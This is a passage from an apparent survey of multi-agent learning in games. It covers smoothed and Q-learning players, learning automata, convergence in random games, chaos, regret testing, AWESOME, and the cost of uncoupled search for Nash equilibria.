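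The game with unequal stakes is a rescaled zero-sum game. Two steps make the payoffs in each cell sum to zero. The first multiplies the column player's payoffs by 3/2. The second subtracts 1 from each player's payoffs where the opponent uses its first action and 1/2 where the opponent uses its second. Almost every two-by-two game is either a rescaled zero-sum game or a rescaled partnership game, in which the same kinds of operations can make the two players' payoffs identical. With slight smoothing, mixed equilibria of partnership games are always unstable.

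Their positive result is also global. In every rescaled zero-sum game, with any number of actions, continuous-time players converge from every start to a unique rest point. The proof measures each player's shortfall, the amount by which its payoff net of the penalty would rise if it switched to its smoothed reply at once. If $x$ and $y$ are the current strategies, $p$ and $q$ the smoothed replies and $A$ the row player's payoff table, one player's movement changes the other's shortfall through the term

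$$(p - x)\cdot A(q - y).$$

With suitable weighting, the two occurrences of this term cancel. The remainder is negative because the penalties are convex, so the weighted total of the shortfalls falls to zero.

For two players, then, smoothing reaches essentially the games that gradient methods with forecasting already handled, and with exact gradients some of those methods are faster. So and Ma's theorem adds games with more players. If payoffs come only from pairwise interactions, and the interactions run both ways and link all the players, an equilibrium qualifies when positive weights $\lambda_n$ exist such that

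$$\lambda_n J_{nm} = -\lambda_m J_{mn}^{\top}$$

for every pair of players $n$ and $m$. Each pair must be in direct conflict, with one set of weights serving the whole group. Jordan's game fails, because player 1 cares what player 2 does but player 2 doesn't care about player 1.

Smoothing also works for players who see only actions. In stochastic fictitious play, each player gives a softmax reply to the opponent's past frequencies. Hofbauer and Hopkins explain that in the long run these frequencies follow the same continuous-time equation. The players' strategies converge along with the frequencies, because a small change in the frequencies changes a softmax reply only slightly. With a fixed $\beta$, a player can keep incurring regret of up to $\beta\ln k$ per round, so Muthukumar and colleagues' impossibility result for players with the best possible regret doesn't apply.

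### Stability and joint welfare

So and Ma connect learnability with welfare through a restricted notion of payoff. They subtract from each player's payoff what its equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponents:

$$\tilde u_n(x) = u_n(x) - u_n(x_n^*; x_{-n}).$$

An equilibrium is *strategically Pareto optimal* if no profile makes $\tilde u_n$ positive for every player at once. Every locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium provably has this property, at least when compared only with nearby profiles.

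In the game with unequal stakes, let $p = x - 1/2$ and $q = y - 1/3$. The row player's restricted payoff is $3pq$ and the column player's is $-2pq$, so one player gains only when the other loses. In Shapley's game, both players can gain at once by making their strategies less alike.

With pairwise interactions the proof takes one line. The weights $\lambda_n$ make the weighted sum of the restricted payoffs zero at every profile, so they can't all be positive. With three-way or larger interactions $J$ changes from profile to profile, and the argument needs several steps:

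1. Take any nearby profile that might improve on the equilibrium. Let each player move only along the line from its equilibrium strategy to its strategy in that profile, so that a single number $t_n$ between 0 and 1 describes player $n$.
2. The Jacobian of this smaller game inherits the imaginary eigenvalues, and so does the Jacobian for any subset of its players.
3. Imaginary eigenvalues come in pairs $\pm i\omega$, whose product is $\omega^2$. If the subset has an odd number of players, one eigenvalue is zero. Either way, the determinant of the Jacobian with its sign reversed is never negative.
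4. By a theorem that Moré and Rheinboldt proved in 1973, some player's gradient along its own line is then no higher at the candidate profile than at the equilibrium, where it is zero. That player's restricted payoff is therefore not positive.

*The Invisible Hand of Stability* (So, 2026), a talk on the same results, sketches the argument in the other direction for two players. If no profile improves both restricted payoffs, one must be negative wherever the other is positive. Because each is linear in either player's deviation, this is possible only if one is a negative multiple of the other, which makes the game zero-sum up to scale.

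So and Ma describe the result as collective rationality, but that description depends heavily on the subtraction. At the equilibrium of the game with unequal stakes, the players earn 2/3 and 1/2. Both would earn more, 0.8 and 0.6, if the row player always used its first action and the column player used its first action 40% of the time. The equilibrium still counts as strategically Pareto optimal because most of the improvement comes from gifts like those in the tricky game. So and Ma acknowledge that learners can't respond to such gifts, and limit their claim accordingly. The theorem is informative mainly about equilibria that players fail to learn, as in Shapley's game, where leaving the equilibrium can benefit everyone.

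### Boltzmann Q-learning

A player who sees only its own rewards can estimate the payoffs in the softmax formula. In Boltzmann Q-learning, the player updates its estimate of each action's payoff as a WoLF-PHC player does, and samples its actions from the softmax of these estimates.

In this literature $\beta$ usually goes by the name of temperature or exploration rate.

Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, showed that players whose strategies depend only on their estimates of each action's value cannot generally play a Nash equilibrium. In the game with unequal stakes, both of the column player's actions are worth 1/2 at equilibrium, but the column player must choose one of them with probability 1/3. A rule that turns equal values into equal probabilities can't do this, and a rule that turned them into 1/3 and 2/3 would fail in ordinary matching pennies,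 where the equilibrium probabilities are equal. Such players can reach a logit equilibrium, which Leslie and Collins call a Nash distribution. They proved that their learners' strategies converge to a Nash distribution with probability 1 in two-player zero-sum and partnership games.

As with WoLF-PHC, the estimates for rarely used actions go out of date. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects this by dividing the learning rate for action values by the probability of the action taken, up to a cap. An action used a tenth of the time gets steps ten times as large, so on average all estimates follow the current payoffs at the same speed.

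Theorists mostly study a continuous-time version. *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) uses the fact that it equals the replicator dynamics in a game with altered payoffs, where each action earns $v_a - \beta\log x_a$. With two actions, let $z = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$ and let $g$ be the first action's advantage. Then

$$\dot z = g - \beta z.$$

Without the last term, this is the score difference that Flokas and colleagues used in their volume argument. The last term makes a player gradually forget its score, so the area of any region of starting points in a two-by-two game shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\beta t}$, which rules out closed loops. Accordingly, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) found in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that play in these games always converges if the exploration rate is positive, though generally not to a Nash equilibrium.

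An eigenvalue $\mu$ of the rescaled Jacobian here becomes $\mu - \beta$. This has the same sign as before, so Q-learners face the same thresholds as softmax learners, including 1/6 in Shapley's game. Crossing a threshold can change the outcome abruptly. When two Q-learning drivers lower $\beta$ below 1/2, their single rest point splits into three, and they drift towards one side of the road. Kianercy and Galstyan also found games with a single Nash equilibrium that have extra rest points over a range of exploration rates, and these points match no equilibrium.

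The amount of exploration needed for convergence therefore depends on the game. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved that learners with any positive amount of exploration converge to a unique logit equilibrium in weighted zero-sum networks, where each player plays two-player games with its neighbours and the weighted payoffs sum to zero. In simulations of larger games, *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) found a critical exploration rate above which Q-learning always reached a unique rest point. This rate was higher in games with more players and in those with more closely aligned payoffs.

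Leslie and Collins also let players learn at different speeds, and found that play then converges in some games where the basic method fails. In *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, they had named Shapley's game and matching pennies with many players as games where ordinary smoothed learners do not converge.

Linearising Shapley's game shows that unequal learning speeds can make its equilibrium stable. At $\beta = 0.1$, below the threshold of 1/6, one player must learn more than about 12 times as fast as the other, and at $\beta = 0.05$, more than about 60 times as fast. The slow player then faces an opponent who has almost finished adapting to the slow player's current strategy. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs, but someone has to decide which of them learns slowly.

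### Automata with barriers

Learning automata, an older family of reward-only learners, keep no value estimates. In the classic reward-inaction scheme, a player shifts probability towards the action it just took if it receives a reward, and changes nothing if it receives a penalty. Such a player eventually gets stuck on a single action.

Hassan, Oommen and Yazidi (2022), in *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games*, prevent this by keeping every probability between $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max} = 1 - p_{\min}$. After a reward for action $i$, a player with two actions updates

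$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + \theta\,(p_{\max} - p_i), \qquad p_s \leftarrow p_s + \theta\,(p_{\min} - p_s),$$

where $s$ is the other action and $\theta$ is a small step size. Payoffs are probabilities of reward. A second version handles graded payoffs between 0 and 1 by multiplying each step by the payoff.

If the two actions currently earn $D_1$ and $D_2$, the average movement of $p_1$ is $\theta$ times

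$$p_1(1-p_1)(D_1 - D_2) - p_{\min}\big[p_1D_1 - (1-p_1)D_2\big].$$

The first term is the replicator dynamics. When both actions earn the same amount $D$, the second term is $-p_{\min}D(2p_1 - 1)$, which pulls $p_1$ towards one half. This resembles the effect of noise on the weighted policy learner, except that the player can make the pull arbitrarily weak by lowering $p_{\min}$. With the row player's payoffs halved to fit the scale and a barrier of $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the rest point of the game with unequal stakes is about (0.504, 0.333).

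Hassan and colleagues prove that in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, the players' *expected* probabilities approach it as $p_{\min}$ and $\theta$ go to zero. The probabilities in any one run keep fluctuating when $\theta$ is fixed. In two-by-two games that have two pure equilibria as well as a mixed one, the mixed one is unstable, as it is for softmax players with little smoothing.

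In a game with an equilibrium at (2/3, 1/3), run for five million rounds, the method's error was about 0.02 with $p_{\max} = 0.99$ and between 0.003 and 0.005 with $p_{\max} = 0.998$. The error was calculated from the mean probabilities over the last tenth of the run, so it can hide continuing movement in those probabilities.

The barrier also determines how fast the learners converge. Near the rest point of the paper's test game, the distance to that point shrinks by a factor of $e$ in about $0.96/(p_{\min}\theta)$ rounds. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\theta = 0.00001$, that is roughly 10 million rounds, which is consistent with the paper's plot of a single 30-million-round run, where the oscillations fade slowly. Making the bias ten times smaller takes at least ten times as many rounds, and reducing the noise takes longer still.

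Hassan and colleagues say that the method extends easily to more actions, but their proofs cover only two. In Shapley's game, the natural extension would have to overcome the same outward push that softmax does. By the linear test, the players settle only if $p_{\min}$ is above 1/9, which stops them from using any action more than 78% of the time.

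## Randomly drawn games

Researchers chose most of the games in the previous sections because some kind of learner fails in each one. To find out how often learners settle in games not chosen this way, other researchers draw the payoff tables at random. They usually draw every payoff independently from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution, and keep the table fixed while the players learn. The results are only a baseline, because real games are not random.

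### How many random games have a pure equilibrium

Suppose two players have $k$ actions each. A cell of the table is a pure equilibrium if the row player's payoff is the highest in its column and the column player's payoff is the highest in its row. Each condition holds with probability $1/k$, and there are $k^2$ cells, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly one for every $k$.

Rinott and Scarsini showed that the probability that a random game has exactly $z$ pure equilibria approaches $e^{-1}/z!$ as the number of actions or players grows. About 37% ($1/e$) of large random games therefore have no pure equilibrium. For two players, the share is 12.5% with two actions each and 33% with ten. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) builds on Rinott and Scarsini's result.

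Games with pure equilibria can have mixed ones too. Almost every game has an odd number of equilibria, so a game with an even number of pure equilibria, including zero, must have at least one mixed equilibrium. As random games grow, the probability of an even number of pure equilibria approaches $(1 + e^{-2})/2$, so at least about 57% of large random games have a mixed equilibrium.

These shares depend strongly on the correlation between the players' payoffs. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) collects formulas that give the size of the effect. With ten actions per player, about one in 9,200 random zero-sum games has a pure equilibrium. A random common-interest game of the same size has 5.3 pure equilibria on average and always at least one, because the cell with the highest payoff is an equilibrium.

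Even a weak correlation matters in large games. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, gave both players the same payoff in a random fraction $f$ of the cells and left the other payoffs independent. The expected number of pure equilibria is then

$$\frac{f k^2}{2k-1} + 1 - f.$$

With $f = 0.1$, the expected number of pure equilibria is 3.4 for 50 actions and 51 for 1,000. If the correlation is negative instead, the number goes to zero as the game grows.

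### Best-reply cycles

Players who take turns playing best replies, as in Hartline's game, can end up at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle. This small game, with invented payoffs, has both.

| | Column: left | Column: centre | Column: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Row: middle | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Row: bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

The best-reply graph has an arrow from each action to the opponent's best reply:

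$$\text{top} \to \text{centre} \to \text{middle} \to \text{left} \to \text{top}, \qquad \text{bottom} \leftrightarrow \text{right}.$$

Players who start with bottom or right stay at a pure equilibrium that pays 3 each, and those who start with any other action follow the four-action cycle forever. Players who only give best replies can't settle at the mixed equilibrium over those four actions, in which the row player splits its play equally between top and middle, and the column player between left and centre. Each player earns 2.5 at that equilibrium and would earn 1 from its unused action.

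Since every action has exactly one outgoing arrow, every path ends at a pure equilibrium or in a longer cycle. Karelas and colleagues calculated that in large games with independent payoffs, the expected number of longer cycles in which each player uses $\ell$ actions is about $1/\ell$, and the longest cycle has length of order $\sqrt k$. The numbers for longer cycles are the same in zero-sum games, so strict competition removes the pure equilibria without adding cycles. Common-interest games have no longer cycles, because each best reply raises the shared payoff.

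Play also enters longer cycles from more starting points. With independent payoffs, players who take turns reach a pure equilibrium from a random start in 88% of games with two actions, 36% with 20 and about 5% with 1,000, by direct count. But Mimun and colleagues proved that this probability goes to one as the number of actions grows if the players share payoffs in any fixed positive fraction of the cells.

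### Do the cycles predict what learners do?

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, compared these cycles with the behaviour of six learning rules:

- a reinforcement rule that makes an action more likely if it earns more than the player has come to expect
- fictitious play
- the replicator dynamics
- experience-weighted attraction, a rule that psychologists and economists have fitted to human play
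- the same rule with sampled actions instead of exact probabilities
- a version in which each player assumes that the opponent uses experience-weighted attraction, and responds to the opponent's predicted next strategy

They drew 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and uncorrelated payoffs, and ran each rule from 100 starting points. Their predictor is the number of actions each player has on longer cycles, divided by the sum of that number and the number of pure equilibria. In the small game above, it is 2/3.

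The predictor accounted for more than 75% of the weighted variation in failure rates for every rule. The fit was better with five actions and worse with 50. However, Pangallo and colleagues averaged the failure rates over all games with the same numbers and lengths of cycles, so the result is much less informative about any single game. The games in which learning could settle also often differed from rule to rule.

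An action that pays almost as much as the best reply can explain part of the error. If an action on a cycle pays 16 and another pays 15, a learner that adjusts gradually may play the second and leave the cycle. When Pangallo and colleagues replaced every best-reply payoff with 1 and every other payoff with 0, the predictor became almost perfect for all the rules except fictitious play. Biggar and Papadimitriou later found an efficient exact test of whether a given cycle attracts nearby learners. The test gives the same answer for continuous-time fictitious play and the replicator dynamics.

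Larger and more competitive games have more cycles. With 30 actions and uncorrelated payoffs, 84% of games have at least one longer cycle, and the predictor averages 0.70. With ten actions and a payoff correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of games have at least one longer cycle.

### Which runs reached a mixed equilibrium?

The failure rates do not separate pure from mixed equilibria, but for some of the learning rules we can partly tell which kind the players reached. Two-player replicator dynamics can settle only at strict equilibria, which are always pure. Pangallo and colleagues also counted a run as successful only if each player's most likely action kept gaining probability while all the others lost it. All the successes for this rule were therefore at pure equilibria.

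Fictitious play settled more often than the cycles predicted, because it frequently reached mixed equilibria, though only in the players' action frequencies.

In games with five actions, players who predicted the opponent's next strategy converged in most cases. In individual runs, they appeared to be reaching mixed equilibria. This agrees with the success of policy prediction, which is also not uncoupled, in two-by-two games.

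### Memory and chaos

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied experience-weighted attraction in more detail. In the version they used, each player keeps a score $s_a$ for every action and updates it by

$$s_a \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,s_a + v_a,$$

where $v_a$ is the action's current expected payoff and $\alpha$ is the rate of memory loss. The player then chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{b s_a}$. The number $b$ is the intensity of choice, which the original papers call $\beta$.

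With $\alpha = 0$, this rule is multiplicative weights. With $\alpha > 0$ and constant payoffs, each score converges to $v_a/\alpha$, so the player ends up playing a softmax reply with smoothing $\beta = \alpha/b$. A rest point of the rule is therefore a logit equilibrium, and a shorter memory has the same effect as more smoothing.

Galla and Farmer simulated games with 50 actions per player and payoff correlations between −1 and 0. Players with short memories settled at a fixed point. With longer memories, their strategies followed repeating cycles or became chaotic, so tiny differences in starting strategies grew until the paths were unpredictable. In one chaotic run, the probability of an action fell as low as $10^{-72}$ between periods of frequent use. The most complicated motion occurred at a correlation of about −0.6.

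Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to more players and to positive correlations, and found this general pattern:

| Payoff correlation | Long memory | Short memory |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | mostly chaos, with some cycles | one fixed point |
| Positive | many fixed points | one fixed point |

For $n$ players with very many actions and uncorrelated payoffs, they calculated that the single fixed point is stable only if

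$$\frac{\alpha}{b} > \sqrt{e(n-1)}.$$

The limit is 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten. Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos may be normal in complicated games with many players.

That conclusion depends on how payoffs grow with the size of the game. Sanders and colleagues scale payoffs up so that expected payoffs still differ noticeably when the opponents spread their play over many actions. If payoffs always have a standard deviation of 1, the same limit becomes $\sqrt{e(n-1)}/k^{(n-1)/2}$. With 50 actions, this is about 0.23 for two players and 0.05 for three, so adding a third player *lowers* the smoothing needed.

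Players can also settle at the single fixed point without reaching a Nash equilibrium. For two players with 50 actions and uncorrelated payoffs of standard deviation 1, the theory implies that each player earns about 0.23 at the edge of the stable region but could earn about 0.52 by always using its best action. Players with even shorter memories could still gain around 0.3 by deviating. They settle because they respond only weakly to their payoffs.

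In two-player zero-sum games, by contrast, any amount of smoothing is enough for players to settle, and they can settle close to a Nash equilibrium. Large random zero-sum games hardly ever have a pure equilibrium, so these players approach mixed ones. With three or more players, play becomes chaotic even in zero-sum games if memories are long enough.

### Many players with two actions each

The newest measurements use a different kind of large game. In Chan and Galla's *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (2026), each player has only two actions and plays a random two-by-two game with every other player, using the same action against all of them.

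In the basic version, no player has a built-in preference for either action. When everybody randomises evenly, both actions earn every player the same amount, so this profile is an exact Nash equilibrium. With payoffs scaled to unit size, Chan and Galla showed that players using the rule above return to it if

$$\frac{\alpha}{b} > \frac{1+\Gamma}{2},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how far the incentives in each pair agree, from −1 for direct conflict to 1 for common interest. At $\Gamma = -0.5$, for example, 100 simulated players settled with $\alpha/b = 0.3$ but kept moving with 0.1. Here the stable region does mean convergence to a mixed equilibrium. As in Shapley's game, though, smoothing causes no bias only because the equilibrium probabilities are equal.

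Chan and Galla then gave the players random preferences for one action or the other. Learning became stable over a wider range of memory lengths. With strong preferences, however, most players used one action almost all the time, so learning was more stable partly because players mixed less.

Limiting the number of opponents can also help learners converge. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which Q-learners on a random network converge to a unique equilibrium. In their simulations, large groups converged reliably if the network limited interactions between agents.

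### Paths to a pure equilibrium

The results for pure equilibria are much better than the cycles suggest. Johnston and colleagues draw a graph whose points are action profiles. An arrow runs from one profile to another if a single player can make that move by switching to a best reply. They call a game *connected* if it has a pure equilibrium and if every profile that is not a pure equilibrium has a path of arrows to every pure equilibrium.

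Among random games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected provably shrinks exponentially with the number of players, as long as each player has few actions by comparison. With 20 players and two actions each, about ten players want to switch at a typical profile, so play can move from it to about ten others. Play can eventually get from nearly any such profile to nearly any other. Almost every game still has cycles, but players can leave them.

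Under a simple rule called best response with inertia, each player in each round plays a best reply to the previous round with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats its last action. Every best-reply path then has a chance of occurring, so in a connected game the players reach a pure equilibrium with probability one and stay there. The rule is uncoupled and uses only one round of memory. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2006 that no rule of this kind succeeds in every game that has a pure equilibrium. But their counterexample contains a cycle with only one possible move at each profile, and such cycles are rare in large random games.

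The number of actions matters when there are few players. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) report that as the number of actions grows, the share of games with a pure equilibrium that are not connected approaches 100% for two players, 1.3% for three and 0.002% for four. Even with two players, paths to a pure equilibrium almost always exist if players may switch to *any* better action instead of only the best one. These results do not cover how long players take to reach an equilibrium.

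### Why connectivity does not help with mixed equilibria

The connectivity theorems cover only games with a pure equilibrium, and about 37% of large random games have none. In games without one, at least one player always wants to switch, so players using best response with inertia never settle on fixed actions. In games with both pure and mixed equilibria, best response with inertia leads to a pure one.

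The randomness in the rule cannot produce the equilibrium mixture either, even on average. In the tram game, exactly one player wants to switch at each of the four outcomes, and play cycles through them in a fixed order. In the long run, the passenger dodges half the time and the inspector checks half the time, whatever their degrees of inertia. At the equilibrium, the passenger would dodge a quarter of the time and the inspector would check a fifth of the time.

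Random two-by-two games are an exception to these negative results. One in eight has only a mixed equilibrium, and learners can converge in all of these with variable learning rates, forecasts or slight smoothing. Games with three or more actions and independent payoffs can almost never be rescaled to be zero-sum. The results of Hofbauer and Hopkins and of So and Ma imply that, in such games, the only mixed equilibria that attract learners under every form of slight smoothing are those in which each player uses just two actions, like the equilibrium at the centre of the cycle in the small game above.

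## Methods for every finite game and their cost

Most of the learners described so far adjust their strategies in a direction that looks profitable, and each of them fails in some game. Other learners keep a strategy while it seems good enough and otherwise draw a new one at random. Players who search this way can get close to an equilibrium in every finite game, but the search can take an extremely long time.

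### Regret testing

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, describe a player who need not even know that an opponent exists. The player owns a shelf of hats. Each hat contains $h$ tickets, and each ticket names an action. In the tram game, a hat with five "dodge" tickets and fifteen "pay" tickets makes the passenger dodge a quarter of the time. The shelf has one hat for every mixed strategy whose probabilities are multiples of $1/h$. The player then repeats four steps:

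1. For a "day" of $s$ rounds, the player draws a ticket from the current hat in each round, takes that action and puts the ticket back.
2. In a small random share of rounds, a phone call distracts the player, who then picks an action with equal probabilities instead.
3. At the end of the day, the player compares the average payoff from ordinary rounds with the average payoff that each action earned during calls. The difference estimates the regret at not having used that action all day.
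4. If any estimated regret exceeds a tolerance $\tau$, the player takes a new hat at random, and every hat has some minimum chance of being the new one. Otherwise the player keeps the old hat.

Suppose that the passenger's hat makes him dodge with probability 0.3, the inspector's hat makes her check with probability 0.2, and the tolerance is 0.1. The passenger is indifferent between dodging and paying, so he keeps his hat. The inspector would earn 0.16 more per round by always checking, so she takes a new hat. If the new hat makes her check half the time, the passenger would earn 0.9 more per round by always paying, so he takes a new hat next.

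Neither player can recognise an equilibrium, because that would require knowing the other's payoffs. Unlucky payoffs can also make a player discard an equilibrium strategy. Foster and Young prove that play is still near an equilibrium most of the time, because players take much longer on average to leave the neighbourhood of an equilibrium than to find one. Since players redraw their strategies at random, they don't get stuck in cycles like those in Shapley's game.

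The theorem covers every finite two-player game and every $\varepsilon > 0$. If the tolerances and call rates are low enough, the hats large enough and the days long enough, the players' behaviour at any sufficiently late time is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The players still occasionally leave an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium and have to search again. If they gradually tighten all these settings, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria. The 2003 theorem for deterministic rules does not apply, because these players redraw at random.

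The guarantee limits how much a player can gain by deviating, but the strategies may be further from equilibrium. If the passenger always pays and the inspector checks a fifth of the time, the passenger cannot gain by deviating and the inspector can gain only 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.25, both would usually keep these strategies, even though the passenger dodges a quarter of the time at equilibrium.

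### Convergence with probability one

Foster and Young left open whether regret testing works in every game with three or more players. In *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, Germano and Lugosi changed the method so that players draw from all mixed strategies instead of a finite set, and occasionally redraw even when their regret is low.

With fixed settings, these players also keep leaving and returning. Germano and Lugosi make them settle by using stages with increasingly long blocks, lower tolerances and less experimentation. Because each new stage would normally restart the search, the players also concentrate their search near the strategies they have already found. The strategies in use then converge with probability one to a single Nash equilibrium in almost every finite game, with any number of players. A version for all finite games converges to an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.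 Germano and Lugosi also have a variant in which players observe only their own payoffs.

This is the strongest kind of convergence an uncoupled rule could offer, but the players must start and end their blocks together and use the same settings.

They also take a long time. For the version with fixed settings, Germano and Lugosi's bound on the number of rounds grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^C$, where $C$ is at least proportional to the total number of actions. If $C$ equaled that total, halving $\varepsilon$ would multiply the bound by about a million for two players with ten actions each. Uncoupled players can reach approximate correlated equilibria in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the number of actions.

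### How much a random rule must remember

Hart and Mas-Colell asked how little memory such a search needs if players know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. For pure equilibria, remembering the last two rounds is enough. A player repeats its last action if no player changed action between those rounds and its own action was a best reply to the others. Otherwise it picks an action at random. All players see the repetition, so they run their tests at the same time, and once they have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes action again.

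To reach a mixed equilibrium, the players use their action frequencies over a block of $K$ rounds as candidate strategies. They choose actions at random until the last $K$ rounds exactly repeat the previous $K$. Each player then checks whether its own frequencies are an approximate best reply to the others' frequencies. If this holds for every player, they all keep repeating the block. Repeating it simultaneously correlates their actions, so in a refined version each player inserts random delays. The joint frequencies then converge to those of an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

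The strategies in use do not converge under this rule, and Hart and Mas-Colell prove that they can't under any uncoupled rule that depends only on the last $R$ rounds and not on the date. The tram game illustrates the proof. Suppose that the passenger has dodged and the inspector has stayed away for $R$ rounds in a row. If the players are at equilibrium, this will happen by chance sooner or later, and the passenger should still dodge with probability 1/4. But if the inspector always prefers to stay away, the passenger should dodge every time. The passenger's own payoffs and everything he remembers are the same in both cases, so he must dodge with the same probability in both, which is wrong in at least one.

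A player with finitely many internal states can avoid this problem, because it can store an old block and stop recording new rounds. Once a repeated block has passed every player's test, each player permanently chooses its actions at random and independently, with the frequencies it used in that block. These strategies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, but the players have stopped learning, so neither would respond if the inspector's bonus later doubled.

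| What players remember | What an uncoupled random rule can achieve in every game |
|---|---|
| The last round | No guarantee, even for pure equilibria |
| The last two rounds | Play settles at a pure equilibrium if one exists |
| The last $R$ rounds, with $R$ large enough for $\varepsilon$ | Joint frequencies converge to an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium |
| A finite set of internal states, large enough for $\varepsilon$ | Strategies in use converge to an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium |

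If a game has several equilibria, this search favours the more mixed ones because more sequences of actions produce them. In a block of ten rounds, a player can use each of two actions five times in 252 different orders, but can play the same given action every round in only one.

Players must sometimes take bad actions when they experiment. In Jordan's three-player game, each player has only two actions, so a player who never takes the currently worse one always plays a best reply, and players who do this never settle.

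Players who see only their own payoffs have a harder task because they cannot tell whether the others have repeated a block. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no single rule with finite memory leads such players to pure equilibria in almost all games that have them. They can still reach approximate equilibria, which may be mixed. Hart and Mas-Colell had expected that these players would have to keep experimenting even at an apparent equilibrium, as Foster and Young's players do during their phone calls.

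### AWESOME and the equilibrium computed in advance

*AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) avoids the blind search by having every player compute an equilibrium before play begins. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". Each player starts by playing its part of the equilibrium. After each block of rounds, called an epoch, it compares every player's action frequencies with that equilibrium.

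If the frequencies differ too much, the player picks an action at random. From then on, it switches at the end of an epoch only if another action would have done significantly better. It also checks whether every player's frequencies are similar to those of the previous epoch, and if they aren't, it forgets everything and returns to the computed equilibrium. A player applies these tests to its own actions too, so that all players using the method restart together.

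The epochs get longer and the tests stricter over time, on a schedule that ensures players have some chance of never restarting again after each restart. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that a player using AWESOME learns a best reply to opponents whose strategies eventually stop changing. When all players use it, their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one. Both results hold for any number of players and actions, and players need to see only each other's actions.

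However, AWESOME requires the players to know the whole game and all compute the same equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, players who computed equilibria separately could choose different ones. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that players running identical programs would agree, or that players could pick an equilibrium at random after each restart until their choices coincide. Either way, the players rely on a joint solution, so AWESOME is independent only in how it reacts once play has begun.

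The published self-play experiments show little learning. In rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's game, the players never rejected the equilibrium they had computed, so they kept playing it. The tests for rejecting it were very lenient. Under the paper's schedule, the 2,500 rounds shown contain about three complete epochs, and even the strictest test in those epochs accepts frequencies that are off by almost 0.25.

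### How long blind search takes

The table gives a rough estimate of how the search time of regret testing grows with the number of actions. It assumes that each hat holds 20 tickets and that both players draw a new hat uniformly at random every day until they hold a suitable pair. A player with $k$ actions has $\binom{19+k}{k-1}$ possible hats. For an equilibrium that uses every action, the table shows the expected number of days if only one exact pair of hats is suitable, and if the number of tickets for each action may be off by one.

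| Actions per player | Hats per player | Days to find one exact pair | Days if one ticket off is close enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 441 | 49 |
| 3 | 231 | 53,000 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 10,626 | 110 million | 43,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 100 trillion | 1.3 million |

The last column is generous to players with many actions, because ten small errors can add up to a large one.

Each day must also be long. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a player may need 625 calls per action to estimate that action's payoff with a standard error of 0.02. If calls make up 5% of rounds, a day lasts 25,000 rounds with two actions and 125,000 with ten. Even by the generous count of days, the search takes about 1.2 million rounds with two actions and 160 billion with ten.

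With ten actions, this is still not enough for the players to be near equilibrium most of the time. If the tolerance is 0.1, or five standard errors, noise could make one of the two players discard a good hat about once in 170,000 days. The search takes more days than that, so each day would have to be longer still.

Hart and Mas-Colell's block method is even slower. For two players with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, their formula gives a block length of $K = 40$ rounds to ensure that neither player can gain more than 0.2 by deviating. A random round matches the one 40 rounds earlier with probability 1/4, so the first complete repetition of a block takes more than $4^{40}$, or about $10^{24}$, rounds on average. At a billion rounds per second, this would take tens of millions of years. Shorter blocks might be enough in many games, but the players cannot know this without knowing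 each other's payoffs.

Someone who knows both payoff tables can do much better. At each equilibrium of a non-degenerate two-player game, the players use the same number of actions as each other. If each player has ten actions, this leaves 184,755 combinations of used actions to check. Each check means solving a small system of linear equations, and an ordinary computer can check them all in seconds.

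### Limits for all uncoupled methods

Better designs could reduce these times, but two general limits remain. One is that players who start out knowing only their own payoffs must communicate information about those payoffs through their actions, and a player with two actions can communicate at most one bit per round.

Hart and Mansour (2010) proved in *How Long to Equilibrium?* that the number of bits players must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, grows exponentially with the number of players. If 30 players have to exchange $2^{30}$ bits and each reveals one bit per round, they need about 36 million rounds. For correlated equilibria, the number of bits grows only polynomially. Babichenko and Rubinstein later proved that it also grows exponentially for approximate Nash equilibria.

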